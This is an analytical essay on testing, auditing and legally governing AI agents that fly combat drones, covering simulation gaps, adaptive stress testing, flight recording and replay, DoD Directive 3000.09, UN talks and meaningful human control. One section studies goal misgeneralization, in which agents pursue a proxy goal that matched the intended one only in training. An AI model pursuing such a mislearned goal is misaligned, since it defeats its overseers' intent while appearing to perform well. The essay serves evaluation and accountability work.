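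### What simulation can add

Simulated fights use so few resources that testers can run almost any number of them. If an agent completed a million without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate in the simulator was below 3 in a million. But if 1% of real fights involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a new kind of jamming, the agent could fail in all of them, and its real failure rate would be about 1% however many more simulated fights it completed.

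Javorsek advised testers to expect a mismatch between simulation and reality. Real flights are too few to measure a low failure rate, but they can reveal this mismatch. In the Have Remy project, test pilot students gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in flight matches that in simulation. Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate an agent's real behaviour in simulation, then develop, test and send out an update within hours. This is a sensible way to use scarce flights, but the company's account includes no figures for how closely flight and simulation agreed.

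Sensors are a likely source of mismatch between tests and combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes how teams in DARPA's ACE programme moved from simulated software to simulations with real hardware and then to live flight. The data that the X-62A received directly from its opponent might amount to fewer than 100 numbers. Operational sensors can produce megabits of data per second, some of it wrong. Warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and an aircraft that loses its satellite signal may misjudge its position by 0.8 nautical miles or more after an hour. An agent that has flown perfectly with perfect information still needs to be tested with faulty sensor data.

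DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme (AIR) is meant to close the gap. In July 2026, its manager, Brigadier General Valpiani, told Aerospace America that agents on the converted VENOM F-16s would fly with the same sensors, communications and simulated weapon behaviour as the operational fleet. After basic flying, the agents are planned to start with dogfights, then move on to one-against-one fights at growing distances, two-against-two fights and finally four-against-four. New human pilots take perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four fights. The agents will also face electronic warfare at some point.

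This sequence adds difficulties gradually, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. Neither the interview nor DARPA's announcement gives a pass mark for moving to the next stage. At the end, DARPA plans to hand the agents to the CCA programme, where they will fly a different aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft turns, accelerates and senses differently from an F-16, so only part of the evidence will carry over.

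AIR also aims to improve the simulations. DARPA's *AIR* describes fast models that capture uncertainty, including uncertain knowledge of the enemy and the effects of deception, and that improve automatically with more data. If this works, testers could see which simulated results are least certain and check those in flight tests.

### Searching for failures on purpose

In random testing, most runs are fights in which nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second program to make the system fail in the way most likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

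The searching program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following the system's instructions. If xₜ is what the pilots do at time t and sₜ is the situation, the program sought the highest value of

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + a final score

The program scored sequences of pilot behaviour higher when they were more likely, according to a model based on radar records of US air traffic. The final score was higher for near-collisions, in which aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and otherwise fell as the distance between the aircraft grew. The program required no information about the internal workings of ACAS X, so testers could use the same approach on a neural network.

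The program found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and 25 of 100 with three. These aren't failure rates, because the researchers chose starting situations likely to be dangerous and the program then searched for the worst outcomes. Most of the near-collisions it found were extremely unlikely. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

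A more worrying result involved three aircraft. Each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three would then get the same instruction and keep approaching each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design problems.

Lee and colleagues also searched for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor. They found 28, arising from 10 of the 2,700 starting situations they searched. ACAS X was much safer overall, but it sometimes warned steeply climbing aircraft too late, a side effect of cutting unnecessary alerts. An air force could compare last month's agent with this month's in the same way and brief its pilots on the results.

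*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing for ships. The method would have to change for combat, because no radar archive shows what an enemy will do in the next war, and an enemy may choose a manoeuvre because it is unlikely. Testers could keep the probability term for wind and sensor errors but drop it for the enemy's moves. The program that beat KataGo was this kind of search. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a failure was impossible or their program had missed it.

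### Learned goals that match only in training

A stress test finds failures only if the testers have defined what counts as a failure. Some agents fly well by every measure but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them to pursue a different goal from the one the training reward was meant to encourage. The drone in the earlier example could be one of these agents, because it may have stayed near its leader to get kills rather than to protect the leader.

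*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may not correct this. In its simplest test, a simulated mouse earns a point for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner of most training mazes, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still score 99% of the maximum. Training that stops within a percentage point of the best possible score could settle on either goal.

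In their experiments, standard training produced the wrong behaviour in this maze until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in a more complex game with keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

An adversary then chose the training mazes by looking for those with the highest regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's actual score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picked more of those mazes. With this method, 1% was enough in the first game too. But in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible score badly. The best possible score would be much harder to estimate in air combat than in a maze.

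The remedy also works only if the reward favors the right behavior in the rare cases. If developers gave the drone points only for kills, no choice of training fights would teach it to protect its leader.

Testers have the same difficulty as the training algorithm. A set of 300 random sorties has about a 26% chance of including a fight in which the enemy ignores the leader, if that happens in only one fight in 1,000. Testers who suspect that the agent has learned the wrong goal can set up that fight deliberately and find out in an afternoon, but somebody has to think of the other goal first. Expert pilots could help by listing what else would explain an agent's good behaviour.

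### What to record and replay

An audit after a flight starts from recordings, which have to include more than the aircraft's path.

| What to record | What it allows auditors to do |
|---|---|
| Software version, processor type and any random numbers used | Run the same agent again |
| Sensor data exactly as the agent received it | See what information the agent had |
| Orders and limits in force | Check whether the agent obeyed them |
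| The agent's commands, and every takeover by a pilot or safety software | Separate the agent's flying from other people's corrections |
| Independent tracks of all aircraft and missiles | Compare the sensor picture with what was really there |

Lockheed Martin found that running the same network on a different chip could make it lose fights it had previously won. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what happens inside the decision-making software as well as what the aircraft does.

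A test range can supply independent tracks, which auditors won't get from an enemy in combat. A drone's recording may also be lost if it is shot down, which would leave auditors with mostly the flights that ended well. A two-hour sortie recorded at 10 megabits per second produces 9 gigabytes, which is easy to store on board but may be too much to transmit during a fight. The drone should therefore transmit at least a short summary of its decisions as it flies.

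Auditors can begin by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the same version of the agent. If its commands differ from those in the recording, the record is missing something, and the auditors should find out what. If the commands match, the auditors can restart the fight in a simulator from any moment and change one factor.

Suppose a drone turned right, abandoning a good attack, and the recording contains a missile warning. The results below are invented and assume 100 replays of each case, with small random changes in position and speed.

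| Case | Turned right | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, with a false warning and no missile | 97 | 100 |
| Warning removed | 4 | 98 |
| Real missile added | 96 | 71 |
| Real missile added, standard evasive turn imposed | 0 | 58 |

A false missile warning caused the turn, which wasted an attack. Against a real missile, the turn would have worked better than the standard one. Auditors should therefore ask engineers to fix the warning receiver and keep the tactic. A pilot who saw only the turn might have demanded that they change the tactic and leave the receiver as it was.

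All four rows depend on the simulator, in which the enemy must react to events that never happened in the real fight. A second simulator, built by another team, would help show whether the 13-point advantage over the standard turn is real.

### Debriefing with people

People reviewing a replay find only what they think to look for, and pilots are good at knowing what to look for. Before the AlphaDogfight final, Heron Systems used TacView, a flight-analysis tool, to study its agent's flight paths. Janes reports that the company held post-mission debriefs with a subcontractor, BGI, to identify performance problems. During that period, it also fixed its agents' habit of flying into the ground when on the defensive. From a win rate alone, the company would have known that something was wrong, but not that it happened when the agents were on the defensive.

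In such a debrief, pilots can say which moment looked wrong, what they would have done and what a competent enemy would have tried next. Engineers can then test each suggestion. Pilots could judge a manoeuvre before learning how the fight ended, so that hindsight does not bias them.

With good recordings, such an audit can establish what happened and whether the agent broke a rule. For example, if the drone had to stay at least 500 feet from friendly aircraft and came within 430 feet of one, auditors can tell that it broke the rule without knowing why. They can also estimate how often this would happen in similar conditions, within the limits of the simulator and the 3/n rule.

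The replays show that this drone turns right when it receives this warning in this position, but they can't reveal the kind of reason a human pilot would give. A pilot might say, "I never turn my back on a fighter that can still shoot." That explanation could be untrue or made up afterwards, but if it's true, it also applies to fights that haven't happened yet. To learn what the drone does when the same warning comes from behind, somebody has to run that case as well.

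## What law and policy require of the human

Suppose a pilot selects an enemy bomber on the cockpit display and approves a drone's shot at it, in a situation nobody tested before the drone was sent to war. The drone turns hard right, away from the bomber, for no reason the pilot can see. Forty seconds later it comes back from the other side and fires. Nearly all the rules on AI weapons concern the shot, and they apply to the turn mainly when it affects what the missile hits.

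### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version and appears to still be in force. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, though its software may track them and choose when to fire. The drone in the example is semi-autonomous because the pilot approved a particular flight of four bombers, and how the drone flies between the approval and the shot doesn't change that. If the pilot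 had approved every bomber of that model in the area, the drone would count as autonomous, because a type of aircraft isn't specific enough to count as the operator's selection.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a drone doesn't need review just because it invents its own tactics, but it would if it had a second mode in which it picked its own targets. The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones. It also exempts supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks, which seems to include Patriot's automatic mode, despite the 2003 shootdowns.

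Every armed system still has to meet requirements on what people know about it.

| Who | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Operator | Training in what the system can do, and a display that shows its status, which actions are the operator's, and how to switch functions on and off |
| Commander | An understanding of how the system works and where its limits lie in realistic conditions |
| Testers | Evidence that it works as anticipated against enemies who adapt, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" |
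| "Relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources that they can audit and explain |

Nobody in this table has to be able to explain a particular turn while it is happening. The requirement to explain applies to technologies and data sources, and the relevant person could be an engineer who sees the recording a week later. But operators as well as commanders are supposed to understand the system's limitations, which is hard for pilots because no course can teach them a limitation that the testers haven't found.

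The directive also requires a new senior review of an updated autonomous weapon if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the original approval. The comparison is with the version the officials approved rather than the previous one, so many small retrainings could add up to a change that needs review, and someone has to notice when they do. After an update to any system, further testing must confirm that critical safety features still work. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

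Critics mostly object to the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 text still does not explain the phrase about human judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The Pentagon had reasons to keep the wording. CNAS (2023) describes the phrase as central to the US position in UN discussions, and the US government argued in a 2018 working paper for those talks that no single level of human judgment suits every situation.

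That argument is partly reasonable, because a pilot who approves one missile over open sea doesn't need the same safeguards as a commander who releases fifty drones near a city. But without a stated minimum, it is hard to show that a particular pilot understood too little.

The policy may also change soon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A month earlier, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described a revised US doctrine for choosing targets. According to that summary, humans initiate action under the present rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. Under such a system, the pilot in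 the example might be vetoing the drone's choice of bomber instead of making the choice.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed stricter rules in 2021. It recommended ruling out autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wanted humans to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene in time.

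Existing law requires anyone who launches an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can make that comparison without a fair idea of what the weapon will do.

The Red Cross test applies to a weapon's effects, and only to weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. A drone that reliably hits only the targets its pilot picked would not fail the test because of a baffling turn, but one that chose its own targets might fail even if it flew conventionally. Like "appropriate", "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Two governments could accept the Red Cross wording and still disagree about whether a neural network that has passed 3,000 simulated engagements is sufficiently predictable.

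### The UN talks in 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2019, its members endorsed non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to a machine. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement.

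The members met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained that the mandate had been watered down.

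The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal that most of the others support. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, but *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the outcome to both Russian and US opposition.

No treaty sets out how well a person must understand an AI weapon, and none is likely before 2028. In the meantime, existing law applies. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The pilot in the example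 has to be able to identify the bomber, but Article 57 doesn't require the pilot to explain the drone's flight path.

### What US and Chinese officials said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Xi had publicly urged the two countries to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

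Bessent described the agreement in two ways that differ in scope. The first, "any military decisions", would cover each missile that a drone fires. Later in the same interview, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who sends a hundred drones to hunt for targets would satisfy this second version by launching the operation, even if no human looked at any of the targets. Both versions require only that a human be involved, and a person can be involved without understanding much.

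The public account of the agreement between Trump and Xi comes from Bessent's interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In 2024, by contrast, the White House issued a statement that Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*).

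Air forces can't write test requirements from a remark in a television interview, but the remark may have some diplomatic value, since China and the US had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). If a drone made an odd turn towards a Chinese aircraft, an explanation through that channel within minutes could matter more than a general promise of human control.

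### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but for years few defined it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons.

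The first condition for meaningful human control, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting, and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, is that its actions trace back to at least one of its designers or operators who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Under this definition, a human may have meaningful control without giving any orders during the fight, but pressing a button without understanding the situation isn't enough.

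Tracking depends on what the drone would have done if the reasons had been different. The pilot wants to destroy the bomber but not an airliner. Auditors can rerun the recorded situation with an airliner crossing behind the bomber just before the shot. If the drone still fires, it fails the tracking condition, even though it hit the right target on the day and flew exactly as the pilot expected. A drone that holds fire may pass, even if the pilot can't explain its turn.

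Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person who understands enough of the system. The pilot knows which bomber to hit but may know little about how the drone handles a lost radar track. The test team may know how it does this but not that the mission will cross a busy air route. A commander who has read the test report and planned the route is a better candidate than the pilot.

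The turn and the shot can get different results.

| Why the drone turned, and what it hit | Does it respond to human reasons? | Does it trace back to someone who understands? |
|---|---|---|
| It evaded a real missile, then hit the bomber | Yes, both the turn and the shot | Yes, if somebody had studied how it evades missiles and accepted the risks |
| It had learned a quirk of the simulator, then hit the bomber | The shot does, but the turn doesn't | The shot does, but probably not the turn, since nobody knew of the quirk |
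| It lost the bomber while turning and hit an airliner | The shot doesn't | Only if somebody understood that it could switch targets in this way |

In the second row, the quirk may have endangered the drone needlessly, but the force still went where a human had decided. An air force would want to fix the fault, but few people would call it a loss of human control over killing. In the third row, the pilot's approval was sound, but the missile hit an aircraft that no human had decided to attack. The directive calls this an "unintended engagement".

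The definition is hard to apply because people's reasons conflict. The pilot wants to survive, the commander would accept almost any loss to stop the bomber, and the law protects the airliner regardless of what either of them wants. A drone can't respond fully to all of these reasons, so someone has to rank them before tracking can be tested. Developers partly do this when they set the rewards, such as the penalty for a collision in the AlphaDogfight example.

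### Where the turn and the shot meet

The pilot approved the bomber as a target, but with a particular shot in mind. In the forty seconds the drone spent turning, an airliner at 450 knots would have flown 5 nautical miles. The missile now comes from the opposite direction too. If the pilot approved a shot towards open sea and the drone fires towards the coast, a miss could have different consequences, although the target is the same.

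The directive partly deals with this by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input. One way to comply would be a permission to fire that expires after, say, 20 seconds and covers only shots within 30 degrees of the original direction. The drone in the example would then have needed new permission before firing. The pilot would need to look again at the target and what lies behind it, but would not need an explanation of the turn.

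A drone's manoeuvres can also limit how much the pilot can check before authorising a shot. Suppose the drone flies into a position where it must shoot within three seconds or be shot down, and then requests permission. The pilot still formally decides, but has little time to verify anything. The law requires only feasible precautions, and the drone's tactics have reduced what is feasible. Testers could measure this effect by recording the time between the request and the last useful moment to fire for each version of the drone. If a version wins more fights but cuts the typical interval from 15 seconds to 4, it leaves the pilot with less control over the decision.

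Sometimes a manoeuvre is itself a use of force. In simulation, Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponents. An uncrewed aircraft flying that way could hit a crewed fighter and kill the pilot, with no weapon release for a human to approve. An air force that requires human consent for every missile launch would be wise to decide beforehand whether it also forbids passes that close.

### Who answers for an unexplained action

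A supervising pilot may be blamed for the failure of a complex system that they controlled only in part. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest to such a failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its crew mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, though the automation had shaped the situation in which they made them.

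Suppose the drone hits an airliner, and an inquiry finds that the pilot saw the strange turn and had forty seconds to cancel the attack. The pilot would look negligent in hindsight, even though only 7.5% of the manoeuvres that look strange to a new pilot in the earlier example are faulty. A pilot who cancelled the attack after every strange manoeuvre would be useless in combat, and commanders might well have said so. The Army's board also judged in hindsight when it wanted to reprimand the officer in the second Patriot shootdown. When a pilot has nothing to go on but how the turn looked, there is a strong case that the pilot supervises in name only.

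Their case is weaker if the pilot had better information. If the display showed "target lost" and the pilot left the approval in place, the pilot's mistake had nothing to do with understanding tactics. Elish warns about who tends to get blamed, which doesn't mean that an operator never deserves blame.

Others hold that commanders can be responsible for a tested system without following each step it takes. Squadron commanders don't approve a human wingman's turns, and often couldn't explain them. Pilots fire homing missiles whose steering corrections they can neither see nor explain, and they remain responsible for the shot. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the operator uses tactics that make it likely only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A drone that manoeuvres for two minutes before it fires is in some ways a slower and more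 complicated version of a homing missile.

The comparison with human pilots is weaker than the one with missiles. A human wingman has studied the laws of war, can refuse an unlawful order and can face a court martial, so a commander who relies on one shares responsibility with someone who can bear it. International criminal law makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act, but a drone can't commit a crime, so that doctrine doesn't apply to what a drone does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for the actions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.

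That conclusion seems too strong for the drone in the example. A commander chose to send it into that airspace, given the evidence of its reliability and the people who were there. If 300 independent test sorties had passed without a wrong target, the commander could rule out a failure rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. That risk may be reasonable over an empty ocean but reckless beside a busy air route. The commander can answer for that choice without knowing why the drone turns right. The directive likewise keeps the department's personnel responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use, although it doesn't divide that responsibility among them in a particular case.

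This is fair only if the commander received the evidence. If the developer knew that the drone could switch targets after a hard turn but left this out of the briefing, neither the commander nor the pilot accepted that risk, and most of the responsibility should move to the developer.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate needs, and meeting one doesn't remove the need for the other. An agent that has turned right after every missile warning in a thousand flights is predictable, even if nobody knows why it turns right. Engineers who know that another agent always turns away from the strongest radar signal understand it, but they can't predict its path without knowing what signals the enemy will send. Holland Michel also observes that the individual actions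 of any autonomous system are somewhat unpredictable, because people use such systems in situations they can't fully foresee.

The two sides of the argument about blame disagree partly because they have different needs in mind. A commander who sends a tested drone needs to predict its effects. An investigator who has to decide whether a bad sensor, a bad tactic or a careless pilot was responsible needs to understand what happened, and so does the pilot, whose career may depend on the answer. Good test results help the commander predict the drone's effects, but they don't give the investigator that understanding. An air force that buys an agent for its win rate and doesn't keep the recordings needed to reconstruct a turn may be able to use the weapon lawfully but unable to show that the pilot wasn't at fault.
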